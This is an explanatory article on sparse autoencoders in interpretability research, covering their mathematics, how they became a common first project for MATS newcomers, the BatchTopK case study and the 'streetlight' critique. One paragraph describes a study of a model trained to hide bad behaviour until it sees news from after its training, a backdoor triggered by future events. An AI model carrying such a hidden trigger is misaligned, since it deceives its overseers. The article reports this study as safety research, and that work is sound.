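# Sparse autoencoders as a newcomer's research project, and the streetlight critique

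## What a sparse autoencoder is, and how newcomers are trained in AI safety research

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers use to split a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. From 2023 to 2025, many newcomers to the field worked on sparse autoencoders as a first project, often in a university group or a mentored programme such as MATS. Critics say these newcomers chose the subject because progress on it came easily, and that their papers did little for safety. Defenders say the work trained researchers, was a reasonable scientific bet, and produced the tests that revealed its limits.

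### Why single neurons were hard to interpret

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for the token, called the activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one unit, called a neuron, so the obvious way to find out what the model is doing is to check which texts make each neuron fire.

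Interpreting a language model one neuron at a time mostly fails. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a "polysemantic" neuron in a small language model, which fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The problem is widespread. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. Only 5,203 of the explanations captured more than half of the variance in their neuron's activity. That is under 2%, a very low rate, though some of the failures may be due to GPT-4 missing patterns that are really there.

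*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offered an explanation, developing an idea that earlier interpretability papers had floated. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a direction in the space of possible activations and allowing the directions to overlap. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly off, the number of available directions grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, others that overlap with it look slightly present as well. If each concept is rare, though, two overlapping ones seldom occur together, and the network gains more from the extra storage than it loses to interference.

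Elhage and colleagues tested this by training a tiny network to compress five invented features, of unequal importance, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a regular pentagon, with neighbouring directions 72 degrees apart. At that angle, a feature at strength 1 shows up on each neighbour at about 0.31, and the network needs a nonlinear step to filter that out.

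Superposition occurs in toy networks. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, and in 2026 other researchers challenged the superposition hypothesis itself.

If the hypothesis is roughly right, one remedy would be to train language models that have no superposition in the first place. Bricken and colleagues tried this but gave up because the neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. They explain this with an example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model gets that one right and has to guess among three words in the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two of the four, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic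 neuron has the lower loss, so ordinary training will tend to produce it. This also means that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues instead left the model as it was and decomposed its activations after training.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

The aim is to find a large set of directions such that every activation is approximately a sum of just a few of them. Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as sparse dictionary learning, and they have stronger methods for it than the sparse autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder because it can handle billions of examples, and because they worried that a stronger method might extract information that the language model itself can't use.

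Training starts with running the language model over a great deal of text and recording its activations at one layer. Call one of these activations **x**, a list of *n* numbers. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns it into a much longer list **f** of *M* numbers:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

Here $W_{enc}$ is a table of weights, $\mathbf{b}_{enc}$ is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The entries of **f**, called latents, are therefore zero or positive. A latent with a value of zero is inactive on this token, and a positive value gives the strength of its activation. Many papers call latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reserves "features" for the concepts the language model is thought to use and calls the autoencoder's units latents. This usage is safer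 because the two are not guaranteed to match.

The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation from the latents:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{dec}\,\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

Each column of $W_{dec}$ is the direction belonging to one latent, so the rebuilt activation is a sum of directions, weighted by how strongly each latent is active, plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small:

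$$L = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{f} \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the latents times a number λ that the researcher picks. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could rebuild **x** from a blend of many latents that meant nothing individually. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a loss of this form and also fixed the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions, without making the latents sparser.

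For example, suppose each activation has two numbers and the autoencoder has three latents, whose directions point 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same three directions as its weights, and all offsets are zero. For the activation (1.9, 0.2), the dot products with the three directions are 1.9, −0.78 and −1.12. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the latents are (1.9, 0, 0) and the decoder returns (1.9, 0). The output lacks the 0.2, so the squared error is 0.04.

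A different encoder could have rebuilt the activation exactly by bringing in a little of the second latent. Whether that is an improvement depends on λ:

| Latents | Number active | Squared error | Sum of latents | Loss at λ = 0.2 | Loss at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.9, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.04 | 1.90 | 0.420 | 0.135 |
| (2.02, 0.23, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 0.449 | 0.112 |

With the heavier penalty the sparse, slightly wrong version has the lower loss. With the lighter penalty the exact version does.

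Real sparse autoencoders work the same way but are much larger. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons, mostly into 4,096 latents and in their largest run into 131,072, using 8 billion recorded activations. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 language models, so that outside researchers would not have to train their own. Each has between about 16,400 and a million latents and was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text. The whole project took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models, with a target of between 10 and 150 active latents per token. In an autoencoder with 256,000 latents and a target of 100, fewer than one in two thousand is active at a time.

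Later designs mainly changed how the autoencoder achieves sparsity. A TopK autoencoder keeps the *K* largest latents for each token and zeroes the others. The JumpReLU design, which both Gemma Scope collections use, learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it. In the first collection, the sparsity penalty is based on the number of active latents, regardless of their size.

The early standard for comparing designs was the trade-off that the table shows on a small scale. Researchers fix the number of latents, train several autoencoders with different values of λ, and plot two numbers for each. The first is L0, the average number of latents active per token. The second measures reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues report the squared error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. Their main, less direct measure is how much worse the language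 model becomes at predicting the next token when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. A design counts as an improvement if it has less error at the same L0, though Lieberum and colleagues noted even then that the field had no agreed measure of an autoencoder's quality.

### Labels, probes and steering

Latents come out of training as numbered columns without names. To label one, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active and looks for what they have in common. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes an unusually clean case in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, a latent that fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese and Greek.

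Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of latents, so Cunningham and colleagues used an automated procedure from OpenAI. A language model reads some texts that activate the latent and writes a description. It then predicts, from the description alone, how active the latent will be on other texts. The latent's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The descriptions are guesses, and some are much better than others. Among GPT-4's descriptions of the first five latents in one autoencoder, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and words beginning with "w" scored 0.55. Another, about actions performed by a subject or object, scored −0.11, which means that predicted activity tended to be slightly higher where actual activity was lower.

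Two simpler techniques often come up alongside sparse autoencoders. One is the linear probe, a classifier for a single concept. The researcher gathers examples that contain the concept and examples that do not, records the model's activation **x** on each, and fits one list of weights **w** so that the sum **w**·**x** is high when the concept is present and low when it is absent. This requires labelled examples and someone who already knows which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder requires neither, and much of its appeal was that it might find concepts no one had thought to check for.

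Steering means changing what a model does by editing its activations while it runs. The researcher takes a direction **d**, multiplies it by a strength α, and adds the result to the activation **x**, giving **x** + α**d** (or subtracts it, to suppress something). The direction can be a column of an autoencoder's decoder, or simply the difference between the activations for two words. In 2024, Anthropic publicly demonstrated the autoencoder version with *Golden Gate Claude*, a model whose answers began to focus on the Golden Gate Bridge when the latent for the bridge was turned up.

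*Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, a project by Sara Price and colleagues that MATS lists under its Summer 2024 cohort, used both of the simpler techniques. The team wanted to know whether a model could hide bad behaviour until it saw news from after its training. Probes on the model's activations distinguished past events from future ones with 90% accuracy, and steering the activations along a direction representing the date changed how often the hidden behaviour appeared.

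### How MATS works

MATS (the letters now stand for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security) is a mentored research programme for people who want to work on AI safety. It has run since late 2021, and MATS says it had supported more than 500 researchers by January 2026. Participants, formerly called scholars, are now called fellows.

Applicants apply to a "stream". One or more mentors lead each stream, which follows their research agenda. The choice of stream largely fixes the broad subject of a fellow's project, and the fellow usually settles the details with the mentor in the first weeks.

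The research phase is short, at ten or twelve weeks in recent cohorts. In summer 2024, in the middle of the sparse autoencoder boom, it lasted ten weeks and had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. Fellows normally work full time and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, with messages in between. Since the Winter 2024 cohort, they have also had a research manager, who MATS says held weekly check-ins and sent the mentors structured reports. The pay is decent for a first research job. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists $1,600 a week for the cohort starting in January 2027, plus housing, office space and weekday meals.

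MATS fellows traditionally hand in a research plan about halfway through the ten weeks and present their results at a symposium at the end. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, which depends on their mentor's endorsement and a blind review of the plan and presentation. MATS accepts around 80% of those who apply, and about three quarters of all fellows continue into the extension. The ten weeks are therefore more of a trial period for longer research, and fellows need something to show by the end.

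A PhD takes years, so a student can spend months learning a field, or have a first project fail completely, and still finish. The pressure on a student comes later, from a thesis committee and from reviewers who want something new. An independent researcher on a grant has more freedom than a student or a fellow, since they proposed the question themselves, but they may have no supervisor to tell them that an idea isn't working, and their next grant depends on persuading a funder that the question mattered. For a fellow, the safe choice is a project that yields a visible result within weeks, on a subject the mentor knows well enough to judge. A fellow therefore has more reason than the other two to care, at the outset, about how quickly a subject gives results. These are inferences from timetables and from who decides what happens next, and many individuals will not fit them.

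Critics of the boom describe the danger with an old joke. A policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight. After a few minutes, the policeman asks whether he is sure he lost them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but he is looking here because this is where the light is.

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where searching is easiest, whether or not the thing one wants is likely to be there.

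## How sparse autoencoders became a common first project

The streetlight critique assumes that many newcomers to AI safety worked on the same topic. Nobody has counted the projects they chose, but dated forum posts, papers and cohort sizes give a fair idea of when the boom in sparse autoencoder projects came and how big it was.

### From a forum post to the large laboratories

The idea reached AI safety researchers on 13 December 2022, when Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field's research first appears. They proposed using sparse autoencoders to take features out of superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, lists replications from June 2023 in toy models and small language models. In July, Logan Riggs tentatively reported more than 600 interpretable features in a small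 language model.

Riggs, Hoagy Cunningham and Aidan Ewart were the lead authors of the paper that followed in September 2023, and Sharkey was the last author. Cunningham was a MATS fellow, and the team acknowledged a great deal of help from the programme. Riggs had support from the Long-Term Future Fund and Robert Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy, both of which fund AI safety work. OpenAI provided model credits, and its automated interpretability team discussed the design of various experiments with the authors. By September 2026, MATS's page for the paper showed 1,062 citations.

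The results were good enough to attract other researchers and left them plenty to do. Cunningham and colleagues used the automated labelling procedure to score 150 latents and 150 directions from each of several alternatives, including random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The latents scored clearly higher in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with independent component analysis, one of the two decompositions, and in the final layer they had hardly any advantage.

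The reconstructions were also poor. When the team put them into layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 25 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 40. In the layers that contain the model's neurons, many latents never fired. The team wrote that they would like to try other autoencoder designs, and they published a separate post on future work when they announced the paper on LessWrong on 21 September.

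Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared two weeks later, on 5 October. The paper probably did more than anything else that year to make the subject famous, and its LessWrong post got 289 points, against 159 for the post on Cunningham's paper. But 11 of the 19 posts in the forum's index for 2023 came before it, so the people who started early were not following a famous laboratory, though those who came later may have been.

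Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who also mentors at MATS, published an open-source replication of Anthropic's work 18 days after it came out. By April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team were scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and doing more basic science on them. That month, five members of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Circuits Updates* (2024) that mechanistic interpretability was a small field "growing quite quickly", and advertised jobs in it.

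Researchers then applied sparse autoencoders to much larger models. Cunningham's team had worked mainly on models of 70 million and 410 million parameters. In May 2024, Anthropic published its latents from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product, and in June OpenAI followed with a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained on the activations of GPT-4. People now had much less reason to hold back out of concern that the method might only work on tiny models.

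### Code, websites and ready-made autoencoders

Meanwhile, other people had removed most of the tedious work. In November 2023, Callum McDougall published browser-based exercises in which a beginner trains a sparse autoencoder and inspects its latents. A week later, Sam Marks released training code and some trained autoencoders. In February 2024, Joseph Bloom released autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model small enough for almost anyone to run.

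Neuronpedia, announced in March 2024, is a website where people can look up a latent, see the texts that activate it most and read a suggested label. SAELens is a code library for training, loading and studying autoencoders. Researchers can add new designs to it, as some MATS participants have, so others don't have to write them again. One scholar in the Summer 2024 cohort co-founded Decode Research, which MATS describes as an organisation for building interpretability tools.

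DeepMind offered early access to its autoencoders for Gemma 2 on 19 July 2024, and the full Gemma Scope collection followed. This made it feasible for newcomers to work on recent models with a few billion parameters.

The MATS and university papers came quickly after the tools. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), a team that included a MATS participant and the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, designed the Switch autoencoder, which splits one huge autoencoder into several smaller "experts" and sends each activation to one of them. This reduces the compute needed for training. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) used models trained on records of chess and Othello games. A good autoencoder ought to recover facts about the board, such as a knight on F3, so the researchers could check the latents against those facts. Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce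 and Sharkey treated an autoencoder as a way of compressing activations, and asked which one gives the shortest accurate description.

### How big the boom was

The LessWrong index is the best year-by-year record. The table shows it alongside the sparse autoencoder papers that have a page or entry on MATS's website, grouped by the year they appeared.

| Year | LessWrong posts on sparse autoencoders | Papers on MATS's website (at least) |
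|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 19 | 1 |
| 2024 | 105 | 6 |
| 2025 | 42 | 3 |
| 2026, to spring | 10 | 1 |

July 2024 alone has 17 posts, nearly as many as all of 2023. The rise and fall are too steep to be an accident of labelling, but the totals are approximate. The index mixes research with beginners' guides and company announcements, lists one post twice, and includes at least one barely related piece, on whether language models are conscious. It also doesn't show which posts were their authors' first projects.

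The MATS column gives minimum counts. The 2023 paper is Cunningham's. The six from 2024 include the three just described and Bussmann, Leask and Nanda's *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). The three from 2025 include SAEBench, a set of tests for autoencoders. The latest paper, *SynthSAEBench*, tests them on artificial data. Two of the 2025 papers had already appeared on LessWrong in December 2024, so the 2024 peak was sharper than the column shows. MATS's own dates don't help, because its Summer 2024 cohort page dates BatchTopK to December 2025, a year late.

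Eleven papers is not many for a programme the size of MATS, which had 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 and about 90 the following summer. The count excludes projects that ended in a forum post or produced nothing, as well as papers by newcomers outside MATS.

Mechanistic interpretability of all kinds featured in 37% of the talks that the winter scholars gave at the end of their programme. If the same share of scholars worked on it, that would be about 23 of the 63, which is a rough upper limit on the number working on sparse autoencoders. For the summer cohort, three of the first fifteen papers on MATS's page are about sparse autoencoders. The others include work on jailbreaks, hidden backdoors and ways of measuring what AI agents can do.

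Conference submissions show a similar pattern. In the autumn of 2024, Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles submitted to ICLR 2025, a major machine learning conference, and made a spreadsheet of those that looked relevant to interpretability. Of the first 97 entries, 17, or a little under a fifth, have sparse autoencoders in the title. That share is probably inflated, because "sparse" and "sae" were among Rigg's search words. Rigg marked five entries as MATS work, and four of those are about sparse autoencoders or circuits built from them. This sample is tiny, but it fits the impression that a newcomer who had already chosen interpretability was quite likely to end up working on sparse autoencoders.

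*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) has the broadest count of papers. Its search ran to 12 October 2026, concentrated on work from 2024 onwards, and found 194 distinct candidates, of which 138 met the survey's criteria. These studies come from anywhere in the world and include work by professors and company researchers as well as students, so the count indicates the size of the literature but is of little use for judging how common sparse autoencoders are as a first project.

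The only estimate of how many people do this work is in Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* entry for 2025, part of a yearly survey of technical AI safety research. The entry gives a figure of 50 to 100 full-time equivalents. This is not a count of newcomers either, since the people named include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The number of individuals could also be far higher than 100. Five people who each spend ten weeks on a project add up to about one working year, so a modest share of short fellowships would raise the headcount a lot.

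Technical AI safety had roughly 500 researchers at the start of 2024. Fifty to 100 researchers would be 10% to 20% of that, or less if the field had grown by 2025, as it very likely had. But 2025 was already past the peak, so the share may have been higher the year before.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a MATS mentor, wrote in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that mechanistic interpretability researchers were "really excited" about sparse autoencoders in 2023 and especially in 2024. The abstract of a talk by Nanda (2024), *Sparse Autoencoders*, calls them "a big focus" of recent work in mechanistic interpretability. "Dominant" may well be the right word for their place in that field in 2024, though no count settles it, but it is too strong for AI safety or MATS as a whole. The available fractions put their share at around a fifth or less, except for the winter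 talks, which show only that it was at most 37%. That is still a remarkable share for a method that hardly anyone in the field had used before 2023.

Newcomers still work on sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a project from the company's fellowship programme on autoencoders that average over whole turns of a conversation.

### Why a beginner could start quickly

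Training a sparse autoencoder fit a beginner's time and budget. Cunningham's team trained each one on 5 to 50 million activations, which took less than an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card that people can rent by the hour. In August 2024 another LessWrong author described how to train one in under 30 minutes with 16 gigabytes of graphics memory, which some gaming computers have. A beginner studying GPT-2 Small didn't need anything like the giant, well-publicized runs at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind.

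Feedback also came quickly. Each finished run gives the researcher a reconstruction error and an L0, the average number of active latents, which can be plotted against those of an existing design. A student could have an idea on Monday and know by Thursday whether it had moved the curve. In a project on whether a model would deceive its developers, by contrast, the student may spend the first month deciding what would count as deception. The feedback loop for sparse autoencoders is short enough that an AI can run it. In March 2026, a LessWrong author posted about having Claude do autonomous research to improve them.

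Newcomers could also vary many parts of the setup, including the rule that decides which latents are active, the sparsity penalty, how training treats latents that never fire, the layer, the model and the training text. Between March and August 2024, people posted at least a dozen modifications on LessWrong, such as Gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Switch and Tokenized autoencoders.

Even a small change to another team's technique could be worth reporting. Early in 2024, Anthropic's team introduced "ghost grads", an extra term in the loss meant to revive dead latents. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that it did worse than resampling, an older remedy that restarts dead latents with new weights. They then multiplied the new term by the fraction of latents that were dead, which made it perform as well as resampling, and concluded that they had no strong reason to switch. They described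 this work in one section of a long progress report. An experiment like that is about the right size for a newcomer's first few weeks.

In July 2024, the interpretability team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a list of more than 45 project ideas for mechanistic interpretability, from which beginners without a project of their own could choose.

Mentors mattered at least as much as any of this, because at MATS a participant's stream largely determines their research subject. For the winter 2023–24 cohort, Nanda took 30 people into a remote training phase. They spent three weeks in lectures, which covered sparse autoencoders, and reading groups, which discussed papers including *Toy Models of Superposition* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. Then they did a two-week research sprint in pairs. Ten went on to the ten-week main programme, where the pairs continued their sprint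 projects. They began it with a topic, a partner, some early results and a mentor whose own team was working on the same method.

A few senior people also co-authored much of the later work. Shallow Review lists 43 papers and posts under sparse coding for 2025. Nanda is a co-author of 12. Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, is on five, and Tegmark is on four, one of them shared with Nanda. At least one of the three is on 20 of the 43. They may not have told anyone what to study, but a mentor who has supervised five such projects can tell a sixth student which bugs to expect and which ideas have already failed, which makes the project easier than one on an unfamiliar subject.

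Finally, there were places to publish small results. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* announced the first academic workshop on the subject, at another major machine learning conference. The organisers accepted papers of up to four or eight pages and welcomed software, data sets and negative results, so somebody with a few months' work could realistically aim to submit. Publishing also mattered for careers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, more than 60% of MATS scholars named their publication record as an obstacle to a career in AI safety.

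Sparse autoencoders were unusual in offering all of these conveniences at once, on a subject that the leading laboratories also treated as important. Few of the conveniences were unique to them. Plenty of other machine learning research is cheap, and small models and open code also served other kinds of interpretability.

### BatchTopK, from idea to paper

For example, Bart Bussmann, an independent researcher, and Patrick Leask, of Durham University, did the BatchTopK project in Nanda's stream at MATS in the summer of 2024.

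Their starting point was OpenAI's TopK autoencoder, which OpenAI's researchers had announced on LessWrong on 6 June. As a formula, its rule of keeping only the *k* largest latents for each token is:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc})$$

This removes the sparsity penalty and the need to guess the right λ, since L0 is always *k*. The drawback is that every token gets exactly *k* latents, however much information it carries. The marker that opens a text carries almost none, but it gets as many latents as a word in the middle of a dense sentence.

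Bussmann and Leask applied the rule to each training batch instead of each token. Their method, BatchTopK, pools the latent values of all *n* tokens in a batch, keeps the *n* × *k* largest and zeroes the rest. Each token still keeps *k* values on average, but individual tokens can keep more or fewer.

Suppose a batch has three tokens and an autoencoder has five latents, with *k* = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the latents' directions are at right angles and have length 1, and that keeping every latent would rebuild the activation exactly. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the latent values the rule discards.

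| Token | Latent values | Kept by TopK | Kept by BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0, 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0 | 3.0, 0.2 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.0, 1.5, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2.0, 1.5 | 2.0, 1.5 |
| C | 2.5, 1.8, 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 2.5, 1.8 | 2.5, 1.8, 1.2 |
| Total squared error | | 2.36 | 0.96 |

Both rules keep six values. TopK has to keep the 0.2 in token A and discard the 1.2 in token C. BatchTopK keeps the 1.2 and discards the 0.2, which raises the error on token A by 0.04 and lowers it on token C by 1.44.

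The batch rule creates a problem once training is over. Whether a latent counts as active on a token now depends on which other tokens happen to be in the batch, and that makes no sense for someone trying to interpret a single sentence. So after training, the researchers replaced the rule with a fixed threshold. They took the smallest value that survived in each of a number of batches and averaged them:

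$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{X}}\left[\min\{z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) \mid z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X}) > 0\}\right]$$

Here **X** is a batch and $z_{i,j}(\mathbf{X})$ is the value of latent *j* on token *i* after selection. In the example, the smallest value kept is 1.2. If it were about the same in other batches, a new token with values 1.6 and 0.8 would keep only the 1.6, regardless of the other tokens in its batch.

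The first write-up, *BatchTopK: A Simple Improvement for TopK-SAEs*, appeared on 20 July 2024, 44 days after OpenAI's announcement. The team trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, using a billion tokens of text. They tried four sizes, from 3,072 to 24,576 latents, and *k* values of 16, 32 and 64. They kept OpenAI's extra loss term for dead latents to make the comparison fair.

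At *k* = 32, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than ordinary TopK across the different sizes, and it did less damage to the language model's predictions. With the size fixed at 12,288 latents, it also did better across the different values of *k*. The fixed threshold worked slightly better than the batch rule it replaced. Applying the batch rule to an autoencoder trained with ordinary TopK gave poor results, so the gain depended on training with the batch rule from the start.

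The team wrote that the result came from a single sweep of training runs and "might definitely be a fluke", and that they had no plans to take it much further. They shared the code and listed follow-ups for anyone interested. They also noted that an autoencoder with a fixed threshold was nearly the same as two other designs, ProLU, which Glen Taggart had posted in April, and DeepMind's JumpReLU, which had come out the same day as the post. Those designs learn a separate threshold for each latent and train differently, but three groups had arrived at much the same design within three months, which shows how crowded the subject was.

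Bussmann and colleagues continued the project and released the paper in December. They added a second language model, Gemma 2 2B, and a comparison with JumpReLU, which had been on their list of follow-ups. BatchTopK beat TopK on both models. The number of active latents varied by token, with only one on some tokens and more than 80 on others. The tokens with very few included the start-of-text marker, as the team had expected.

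BatchTopK had mixed results against JumpReLU. On GPT-2 Small, it did better on both measures at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, it always had lower reconstruction error, but it did less damage to the model's predictions only at the sparsest setting, *k* = 16. At 32 and 64, JumpReLU did less damage to predictions, which is the measure closer to what the language model actually does. BatchTopK's more dependable advantage is convenience. A researcher who wants an average of 32 active latents can set that number directly, whereas with JumpReLU they have to train several autoencoders with different penalties and see which comes closest.

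The team did not test whether people could make more sense of the latents. They argued that BatchTopK is so similar to TopK that its latents should be about as interpretable, which is plausible but isn't evidence of an improvement. They also did not try the autoencoder on a downstream task, meaning a task that someone wants done for its own sake. The paper was respectable by the standards of the time, with a clear idea, a fair comparison and a measured improvement. It was accepted as a poster at a workshop of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest machine learning conferences.

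It also gave other people something to improve on. In *Distribution-aware feature selection for SAEs*, Narmeen Oozeer, Nirmalendu Prakash and colleagues point out that pooling a batch can cause an "activation lottery", in which a few latents with very large values crowd out smaller but more informative ones. They propose another variant to address this.

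## The streetlight critique: choosing problems and evidence because they are easy

Critics of the sparse autoencoder boom use "streetlighting" for two faults: working on a problem because progress on it comes easily, and supporting a method with whichever results were easiest to get. A project can have one fault without the other. BatchTopK was a convenient problem for newcomers, but its inventors didn't pick flattering examples, and they reported the comparisons in which it did worse. Golden Gate Claude was closer to the reverse. Training a sparse autoencoder on a commercial model was difficult and expensive, but Anthropic could choose the Golden Gate Bridge latent for its demonstration from a huge number of latents.

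### Why researchers might drift towards easy problems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth made the best-known version of the first charge in *The Field of AI Alignment* (Wentworth, 2024), posted in December 2024. He wrote that the large majority of people in AI safety work on easy problems rather than plausible bottlenecks to humanity's survival. He took this as given, linked to older posts that make the case, and said that answering every researcher's defence would take hundreds of pages. The post explains how the field came to be this way, so it offers little to readers who doubt the claim itself.

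Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two hypothetical newcomers, Alice and Bob. Both have just finished computer science degrees at a mid-tier university, and they enter MATS or a similar programme, or get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if something has tampered with the sensors its overseers rely on. Bob works on debate, in which AIs argue against each other in front of a human judge. After a few months, Alice understands why her problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob has some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing about any real bottleneck, but that is very hard to measure, while his results are easy to see.

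Selection of this kind can work fast, even if nobody changes their mind about which subject matters more. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard subject and an easy one. In each round, 80% of those on the easy subject and 20% of those on the hard one get results they can show, and only they continue. After one round, 40 of the remaining 50 people are on the easy subject. After two rounds, 32 of the remaining 34 are, or 94%.

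The numbers would be the same if the easy subject were also the more valuable one. Wentworth acknowledges that, under his model, the easy things may turn out to be the right things to work on. So the fact that many people work on a tractable subject is not, by itself, evidence that the subject is unimportant.

Wentworth doesn't think selection explains everything, because he also sees individual newcomers turn away from hard problems, which he calls "flinching away". Carol, who is also interested in eliciting latent knowledge, notices that sensor tampering could make a problem undetectable, in which case trial and error would fail. She briefly wonders whether anyone could do without accurate sensors, but when she sees no starting point within a few seconds, she goes back to something easier. Afterwards, she may justify this by adding an assumption that simplifies the problem, saying that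 partial progress still helps, or hoping that near-term AI systems will solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she never considers the matter, because the people around her act as if her work is useful.

Wentworth's evidence for flinching is thin. He says a workshop where people tried to solve levels of the puzzle game Baba Is You at the first attempt reliably reproduced the habit of adding a convenient assumption. He also says that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation. This makes the idea very hard to test, because a researcher with a good reason for choosing an easier problem looks the same as one with a bad reason. Telling them apart requires assessing the reason itself, which Wentworth elsewhere asks people to do.

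The last part of his account is about recruitment. He thinks most people came into alignment through university clubs of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. These clubs attract fairly typical science and engineering undergraduates, but he thinks making any progress on the hard problems takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc. He would recruit people at that level and have them form a mostly separate community. In the comments on *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explained that he mainly meant the large body of applied mathematics that physicists can draw on, and that self-study could in principle supply most of it.

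There are other reasons to avoid the hard problems. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy pointed to the history of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which pioneered theoretical work on alignment and then more or less declared defeat. She thinks many people concluded that all such work was doomed. They may have been wrong, but a newcomer who avoids a problem because its pioneers gave up on it is acting on a reason rather than the reflex Wentworth describes.

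### Whether the argument fits sparse autoencoders

Wentworth's post doesn't mention sparse autoencoders. To extend the argument to them, a critic first has to show that research on them gives visible results quickly. This is easy to accept, since a beginner could train and compare autoencoders in little time.

The critique also depends on the claim that visible results determine who stays. Judging by the MATS figures, this selection seems fairly mild. Only about a quarter of fellows leave before the extension, compared with half in the first round of the example above, and some of those fellows presumably leave for jobs. Selection may well be harsher later, when people apply for grants and permanent posts.

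Selection on results can't directly explain a newcomer's first project, because a newcomer has no results yet, but it could work through mentors. A mentor whose students publish a lot becomes better known and may attract more students, who then start on the same subject. Sparse autoencoder papers are concentrated around a few senior co-authors, which fits this explanation. However, we would see much the same pattern if those people were simply good mentors with a promising subject.

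Ease is a much better explanation for why later researchers chose sparse autoencoders than for why the first ones did. Those who started in early 2023 had almost none of the later tools and teaching materials, and didn't know whether the method would work on a language model at all.

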